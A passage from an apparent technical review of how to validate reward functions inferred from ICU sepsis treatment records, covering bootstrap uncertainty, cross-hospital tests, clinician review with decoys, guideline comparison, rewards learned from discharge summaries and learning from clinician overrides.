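Even a method that passes these tests will return a somewhat different reward for a different sample of patients. Repeating the algorithm on the same records shows only how much its random starting point matters. To estimate the variation between samples, the analyst can use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws patients at random with replacement, reruns the analysis and records how much the result changes. The analyst should draw whole patients, because time windows from one patient are not independent, and should refit the clusters and the transition model each time. A cluster in one run may have no counterpart in another, so it makes sense to compare the rewards each run assigns to a fixed set of patients.

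The bootstrap works badly for rare states. If 18 of 20 patients in a cluster received a vasopressor, about 12% of resamples will contain only treated patients. The log-odds of treatment in those resamples are infinite, so the spread of the results depends mostly on how the analyst limits extreme values.

With Bayesian IRL, more data won't narrow the distribution over rewards in every direction. Two equivalent rewards predict the same decisions, so the records can't change their relative probability. If the prior makes one of them twice as plausible as the other, it will still be twice as plausible with records from a million patients.

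van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, get around this by estimating quantities on which all the equivalent rewards agree. One is the difference in value between two policies, which shaping leaves unchanged. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the analyst can therefore calculate it with the logarithm of the clinicians' policy as a stand-in for the reward.

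In the two-state example, suppose clinicians follow the model with a reward of 1 for adequate pressure, and have a real choice only when pressure is low. In that state, they raise the dose about 56% of the time. Under the true reward, always raising is worth 8.78 and always holding 7.30, a difference of 1.48. The stand-in reward is log 0.56 for raising, log 0.44 for holding and 0 for adequate pressure. Under this reward, always raising is worth −0.71 and always holding −2.20, so the difference is again about 1.48.

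The agreement holds only for the transition model and discount factor behind the original decisions. If raising the dose worked 40% of the time instead of 80%, the true difference would be 0.53 but the stand-in would give 0.92. Van der Laan and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value of treatment with a new drug requires further assumptions about the reward.

The method builds confidence intervals by estimating the policy and the values flexibly, then correcting the main bias that this introduces. In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, its 95% intervals contained the true value 97.0% of the time for a fixed policy and 94.3% of the time for one that adapts to the reward. With 2,500 or 5,000 trajectories, they contained it between 90.0% and 93.7% of the time. These are good results, but the simulations had only two state variables and four actions, far fewer than a typical sepsis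 model has.

The intervals also rely on strong assumptions. Clinicians must choose treatments according to the maximum causal entropy model, the analyst must know the clinicians' discount factor, and the state must contain everything relevant from the past. Every treatment must have a reasonable chance of being used in every state, which is not true of high vasopressor doses for mildly ill patients. The theory assumes trajectories of a fixed length, but many intensive-care stays end early.

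In an application to a 1987 survey, the inferred reward depended strongly on the assumed discount factor. The data cover 731 illnesses among employed people, who decided each day whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. To identify the reward, van der Laan and colleagues set it to 0 for going to work without seeing a doctor. The inferred reward for staying home without seeing a doctor, at the start of an illness, was 0.18 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.43) with a discount factor of 0.90 and 0.86 (0.35 to 1.37) with a discount factor of 0.99. An analyst would be confident that people preferred to stay home only with the higher discount factor, because only that interval excludes 0. Neither interval accounts for uncertainty about the discount factor.

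### Testing at a second hospital

A test at another hospital covers some of what these intervals leave out. The analyst should keep the reward from the first hospital fixed, including the rules for scaling and clustering patients, and estimate a new transition model from the second hospital's records. The analyst can then compare the best policy for that reward in the new model with what the second hospital's clinicians did. The natural baseline is an imitation policy carried over unchanged from the first hospital, since the usual argument for inferring a reward is that it should still apply after a change that makes a copied policy fail.

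Jeong and colleagues already have two suitable datasets, but they would need to align the cohorts first, because one is centred on the onset of sepsis and the other begins when patients arrive. They also replaced creatinine with an estimate of kidney function in the second dataset, so a reward that uses creatinine could not transfer directly.

If the reward predicted treatment at the second hospital better than the imitation policy did, that would be good evidence that it captures something more general than local habits. If both predicted equally well, the hospitals might be too similar for the test to distinguish the reward from the imitation policy. If the reward predicted poorly, the result would be harder to interpret, because clinicians at the two hospitals might have different aims or staff might record the same measurements differently.

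A planted-reward test avoids this ambiguity because the researchers control everything in it. If a method can't recover a reward even when its own assumptions hold, there is little reason to trust what it infers from hospital records. Passing the test shows that the method can work if clinicians choose treatments as the model assumes and the data include what they respond to. Zhao notes that in real sepsis care, the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons the records only partly capture. Researchers can hide measurements in a simulator to see how much such gaps would impair reward recovery, but they can't learn from it how large the gaps are in real hospital records.

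## Comparing an inferred reward with what clinicians say and write

Researchers can check whether a reward inferred from real records matches clinicians' aims by asking clinicians to review it or by comparing it with guidelines and clinical notes.

### What expert review can establish

Expert review is good at catching rewards that are clearly wrong. Chang and colleagues checked their graphs against normal clinical ranges and against a reward that clinicians had designed for an earlier study. Their linear reward favoured lower systolic blood pressure and deeper coma in patients being treated for low blood pressure. No intensivist would accept those aims, so a reviewer could reject this reward even though it was among the best at matching clinicians' actions.

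A favourable review is weaker evidence. Chang and colleagues' preferred reward, which has a curve for each measurement, agreed with the clinician-designed one on MAP and lactate. But it also gave high rewards for a systolic pressure near 200 and for low blood oxygen, which they describe as artefacts of the model. They may well be right, but if researchers accept sensible curves as clinicians' goals and dismiss strange ones as artefacts, no graph can be evidence against the method. The one intensivist who reviewed Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's reward found a plausible reason for a low-pressure boundary at 47 mmHg, but could probably have justified a boundary at 55 mmHg too.

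Neither review had clinicians choose between the inferred reward and equally plausible alternatives, so a clinician who approved of the inferred reward might have approved of many others. One reviewer's opinion also can't show whether intensivists agree with one another.

### A stronger test

A better study would recruit a dozen or more clinicians who had no part in building the model. Before seeing any reward, they would write down judgements such as whether a patient with a MAP of 58 and a lactate of 1.5 is worse off than one with a MAP of 70 and a lactate of 4. The researchers would compare the inferred reward with these answers. They would also need to measure how often the clinicians agreed with one another, because matching 75% of a clinician's answers is a good result if two clinicians match on 78%.

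The clinicians would then see the inferred reward mixed with decoys, without knowing which was which. Some decoys could be copies of the inferred reward with a boundary moved, for example from 47 to 55 or 65. Another could come from running the same method on records with treatments shuffled between patients. If 12 clinicians each picked one of five rewards at random, six or more would pick the inferred one only about 2% of the time. This assumes they choose independently, but clinicians with similar training may all prefer the curve that looks most like one in a textbook, so the researchers should repeat the test with several sets of decoys.

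The most useful decoys would be rewards that fit the treatment records equally well, like the rewards for survival and for normal blood pressure in the earlier example. Clinicians can say which of these is closer to what they want. Their answer would still show only what they say they aim for, which may differ from what the clinicians who treated the patients in the records aimed for.

No published sepsis study appears to have tested an inferred reward this way, although researchers have run comparable studies of AI advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 228 US critical care physicians each made six difficult treatment decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have chosen it 31.8%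 of the time if they had always followed the advice. They evidently didn't accept whatever the program suggested, which is encouraging for a test with decoys.

Other experiments have included deliberately bad recommendations. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* tested its six simulated sepsis patients on doctors who had not designed them, and they agreed with 93% of the "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Bad recommendations that look plausible would be harder to judge, since *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* points out that managing blood pressure and circulation in sepsis has no gold standard. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* had an independent panel of intensivists check its unsafe recommendations, and it raises the related objection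 that such labels are subjective. That is less of a problem for a study of aims, because it sets out to measure clinicians' opinions.

### Checking single patients against their notes

Clinicians can also review individual patients' records. Ji and colleagues, a team of four including a physician, did this in *Trajectory Inspection*, an early study of the AI Clinician's method. They rebuilt the program from MIMIC-III data on 20,090 admissions and looked for cases where it recommended unusually aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. For each case, they simulated five possible futures under the program's policy and compared them with the patient's notes.

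One patient was recovering well from her heart bypass surgery. Clinicians had seen patients in the same state 632 times, and their most common treatment was about 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. The program recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which clinicians had given only six times. All six patients had survived, while 13 of the 161 who received the common treatment had died. The notes showed signs of fluid in her lungs, and her clinicians were giving drugs to remove fluid when the program would have added more.

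The other patient had pneumonia and advanced lung cancer. He survived in every simulated future, but fluids and vasopressors could not have cured the cancer. Twelve days after the recorded trajectory ended, the patient, his family and the clinicians chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. Ji and colleagues suggest that his clinicians might already have been aiming for comfort while the program was optimising for survival.

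The researchers then checked whether the same problems appeared across the dataset:

- In the simulations, 52.8% of patients who left intensive care and survived were still on a vasopressor when they left. In the records, 4.9% were.
- The model expected patients to leave too early. The data preparation ended every trajectory after 20 windows, even if the patient was still in intensive care. The model doesn't keep track of time, so it spread these artificial endings over earlier windows.
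- In the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest, clinicians had given it an average of only 6.4 times. Their usual choice was no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the program recommended one in 87.

These results matter for IRL, which often uses the same kind of transition model, although they don't test an inferred reward. If patients in the model can go home safely on a high vasopressor dose, the model doesn't show why real clinicians reduce the dose first. An IRL algorithm might then infer a reward that penalizes the drug itself.

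Researchers could read the notes of the patients whose treatment the inferred reward explains worst. The notes might mention something missing from the model, such as heart failure or a decision to stop treatment. Notes have an advantage over a reviewer's comments because clinicians wrote them before anyone had inferred a reward. A reader can still find a convincing explanation in two patients' notes that may not hold for others, so Ji and colleagues were right to follow each observation with a count across the whole dataset.

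### Comparing rewards with the sepsis guidelines

Written guidelines provide targets that don't depend on a reviewer's reaction to a graph. The newest for sepsis is SCCM's 2026 edition. ESICM's *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released* (2026) notes that patient and family representatives helped write it, so its targets show what a broad panel endorses.

Chang and colleagues' reward seems to match the guidelines' initial MAP target of 65, but it falls only after MAP passes 100, while SCCM recommends 65 "over higher MAP targets". A program following this reward might therefore raise the vasopressor dose in a patient whose MAP is already 75, which the guidelines would not support. The reward also can't include the lower target for older patients, because it treats each measurement separately and so can't make the effect of MAP depend on age.

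A healthy lactate value also differs from a treatment target. SCCM suggests repeated lactate measurements to guide treatment, but it doesn't want clinicians to keep giving fluids until lactate is normal. A reward that penalises high lactate but not fluid use could lead a program to do this if the model predicts that more fluid will lower lactate.

Fluids are the hardest to compare, because the guidelines' advice changes over the course of treatment. SCCM advises a large volume at first but suggests actively removing fluid after the acute phase, although it rates the evidence for removal as very low certainty. An extra litre could therefore be desirable on the first day and undesirable on the third. A reward that includes neither the phase of illness nor the fluid already given would average over these two situations.

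To judge whether clinicians followed the guidelines, researchers should use the edition in force when the clinicians made their decisions, not the 2026 one.

### What a mismatch means

A mismatch with the guidelines could mean that the reward is wrong, that clinicians departed from the guidelines, or that they had an aim nobody wrote down. To investigate Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's boundary at 47, researchers could start by plotting how often clinicians began or raised a vasopressor at each MAP. If clinicians usually acted at around 65, the boundary doesn't describe their treatment target. If they often left patients at 55 without more treatment, they probably departed from the guidelines, perhaps for good reasons.

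The plot needs no IRL, but it can't reveal an unstated aim. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez give the example that raising blood pressure is useless if the patient then dies, which seems too obvious to state. Asking clinicians about trade-offs is a better way to find such aims than asking them to list their goals. For example, researchers could ask whether a clinician would accept a MAP of 60 to halve the vasopressor dose. If many said yes, a reward based only on blood pressure would omit something they care about.

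### Learning a reward from discharge summaries

Clinical notes can also be used to build a reward. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, using discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. Their method looks for a reward that ranks patients' trajectories in the same order as scores derived from the summaries. It doesn't assume that clinicians' treatments were good.

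The researchers used 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, with the usual four-hour windows and 25 treatments. They gave each summary to a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, together with the patient's initial SOFA score, length of stay and dialysis status. The model scored each case from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible illness |
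| 3 | Survived with severe lasting complications, or close to death |
| 4 | Survived with a partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with a good recovery |

Pairs of patients with different scores then become preferences. If one patient scored 5 and another scored 2, the trajectory of the first is preferable. The reward is a neural network that takes the patient's state and treatment in each window, and R is its total over a trajectory. The probability of preferring trajectory i to trajectory j is

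P(i preferred to j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, the first trajectory has a 73% probability of being preferable. Training adjusts the network so that the better-scored trajectory gets the higher total, with a wider gap when the scores are further apart.

Some summaries hardly mention sepsis treatment, so the language model also rates each one's relevance from 0 to 1. Each pair's weight is the difference in scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. A pair with scores of 5 and 2 and relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. A pair with scores of 4 and 3 and ratings of 0.9 and 0.3 has a weight of 0.27, one-eighth as much. This weighting reduces noise from uninformative summaries but also gives more influence to patients whose doctors documented shock treatment thoroughly.

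### How well the reward matches patients' outcomes

On held-out patients, the average reward per window had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the quality scores. Tan and colleagues compared their reward with one based on survival alone, one based on survival, SOFA and lactate, and one based on survival and NEWS2, an early-warning score calculated from vital signs. As a control, they shuffled the quality scores between patients and retrained the reward.

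The reward from the summaries had the strongest correlation with days alive and free of organ support in the first week, at 0.48. The correlations for the other three ranged from 0.22 to 0.38, and the shuffled version was close to zero. Without the relevance weight, the correlation fell slightly, to 0.44. Tan and colleagues say that their reward was more strongly associated with outcomes, including mortality, than the alternatives were, but in their figures its correlation with mortality was weaker (−0.57) than that of survival alone (−0.64) or SOFA and lactate (−0.63).

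They then trained a policy on each reward with the same algorithm. To avoid scoring policies by their own rewards, they measured how far each patient's treatment was from each policy's recommendations and related this distance to the patient's outcomes. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of severity. The table shows the change in each outcome when the distance increases by one standard deviation.

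| Policy's reward | Days free of organ support | Hours until shock resolved | Log-odds of death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | −0.84 | +7.8 | +0.48 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.64 | +5.4 | +0.50 |
| Survival only | −0.62 | +5.1 | +0.50 |
| NEWS2 | −0.49 | +6.5 | +0.31 |
| None (random treatment) | +0.21 | −4.2 | −0.01 |

Patients whose treatment was closer to the summary-based policy spent more days without organ support and came out of shock sooner. The association with mortality was about the same as for the survival reward. The overall pattern was similar in 4,404 patients from a hospital in Amsterdam, which is better evidence than a second result from the MIMIC hospital would be.

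Tan and colleagues call these results associations, but the associations are themselves hard to interpret. The study counts vasopressors as organ support and treats any patient on one as still in shock. If a clinician gives a vasopressor when the policy recommends none, the distance from the policy grows and, by definition, the patient loses time free of organ support and stays in shock for longer. The policy favours minimal treatment for less severely ill patients, and treatment further from it tended to involve more fluid and more vasopressor. Its advantage could therefore come partly from recommending low doses.

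The random policy's results support this concern. Treatment that differed more from this policy was associated with shock resolving 4.2 hours sooner, even though the policy uses no information about patients. Random doses average out to a medium level, so patients who received no treatment differ more from the policy than those who received medium doses, and untreated patients also tend to be healthier. A policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors would have been a useful comparison, as it was for off-policy estimates.

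### Whose judgement the scores contain

The researchers ranked the outcomes in their instructions to the language model, using summaries in which doctors had described what happened to their patients without ranking it. Under these instructions, an abrupt, possibly avoidable death ranks below an expected one, and new, lasting dependence on dialysis "strongly favors Score 3". A patient who leaves for a hospice also normally scores 3, above anyone who died in hospital. Some patients and doctors might rank these outcomes differently, and the researchers didn't ask patients.

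Three clinicians checked the scores for 150 summaries. Their agreement with the language model was 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, almost the same as their agreement with one another (0.92). This is good evidence that the model applies the instructions as a clinician would. But the clinicians were co-authors and used the same scoring scheme, so their agreement doesn't show that other clinicians would endorse the scheme.

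The scores also depend heavily on how the stay ended. A patient who died cannot score above 2, however good the care was. The summary covers the whole hospital stay but the trajectory covers at most 72 hours, so a complication two weeks later can lower the reward for treatment on the first day.

Clinicians have a similar bias when they judge care. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors rated decisions in written cases that differed only in the final sentence. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care*, 191 participants, mostly emergency physicians, gave lower ratings after a bad outcome in three of four cases.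 Doctors already know how the stay ended when they write discharge summaries, so the same bias could affect the summaries.

Tan and colleagues' reward therefore represents the outcomes that scored well when a language model applied the researchers' scoring scheme to doctors' accounts. It may be a reasonable goal for a treatment program, but it is much weaker evidence of what clinicians were aiming for when they chose a dose, because the method doesn't require the reward to account for their choices. Notes written during the stay would be better evidence of those aims, particularly if they gave a reason for each change in treatment.

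### Asking stakeholders and studying overrides

Researchers could also ask patients and clinicians directly which outcomes they prefer, though the two groups may disagree. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, cite a survey about six features of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients ranked the method of taking the drug second and the frequency third, while health providers ranked these two last.

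Templin and colleagues propose a method that learns how much weight to give each group's feedback, but they tested it only on 10,000 artificial cases about outcomes such as taking medication as prescribed. A program generated the "community" feedback by randomly reversing some correct answers, and the "physician" feedback by biasing answers toward good adherence. The method gave less weight to whichever source the researchers made less reliable, so the weighting responds to noise and bias as intended. Because no patients or physicians took part, the test doesn't show what anyone does, says or endorses. With real participants, the method could show what they endorse.

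Clinicians' responses to a program's recommendations are another possible source of evidence about their aims. Ordinary treatment records show the dose a clinician chose but not the alternatives they rejected. If a program suggests 0.3 micrograms of norepinephrine and the clinician gives 0.1, the record includes both the rejected dose and the chosen one. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose learning a reward from such overrides. They work for the company Altitude and developed the idea for chronic illnesses such as heart failure. They have not yet reported results.

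Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons why clinicians override a program's recommendation. The clinician may have information that the program lacks, disagree with the recommendation, lack time or staff, have to follow a local protocol, or lack the skill or confidence to carry out the treatment. Only disagreement is direct evidence about the reward. Clinicians don't label their reasons, so the program would have to infer them. If it misclassified a lack of confidence as disagreement, it could learn to stop recommending a good treatment, and clinicians would then have no further chance to accept it.

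An override shows what a clinician does when offered an alternative, but it shows what they endorse only if they changed the recommendation because they disagreed with it. Accepting a recommendation can be even weaker evidence of what they endorse, since Singh and colleagues warn that some clinicians accept nearly everything. In sepsis care, a program could ask for a one-line reason whenever a clinician changed a recommended dose, but this would interrupt urgent work. Asking about a random sample of changes soon afterwards might be more practical.
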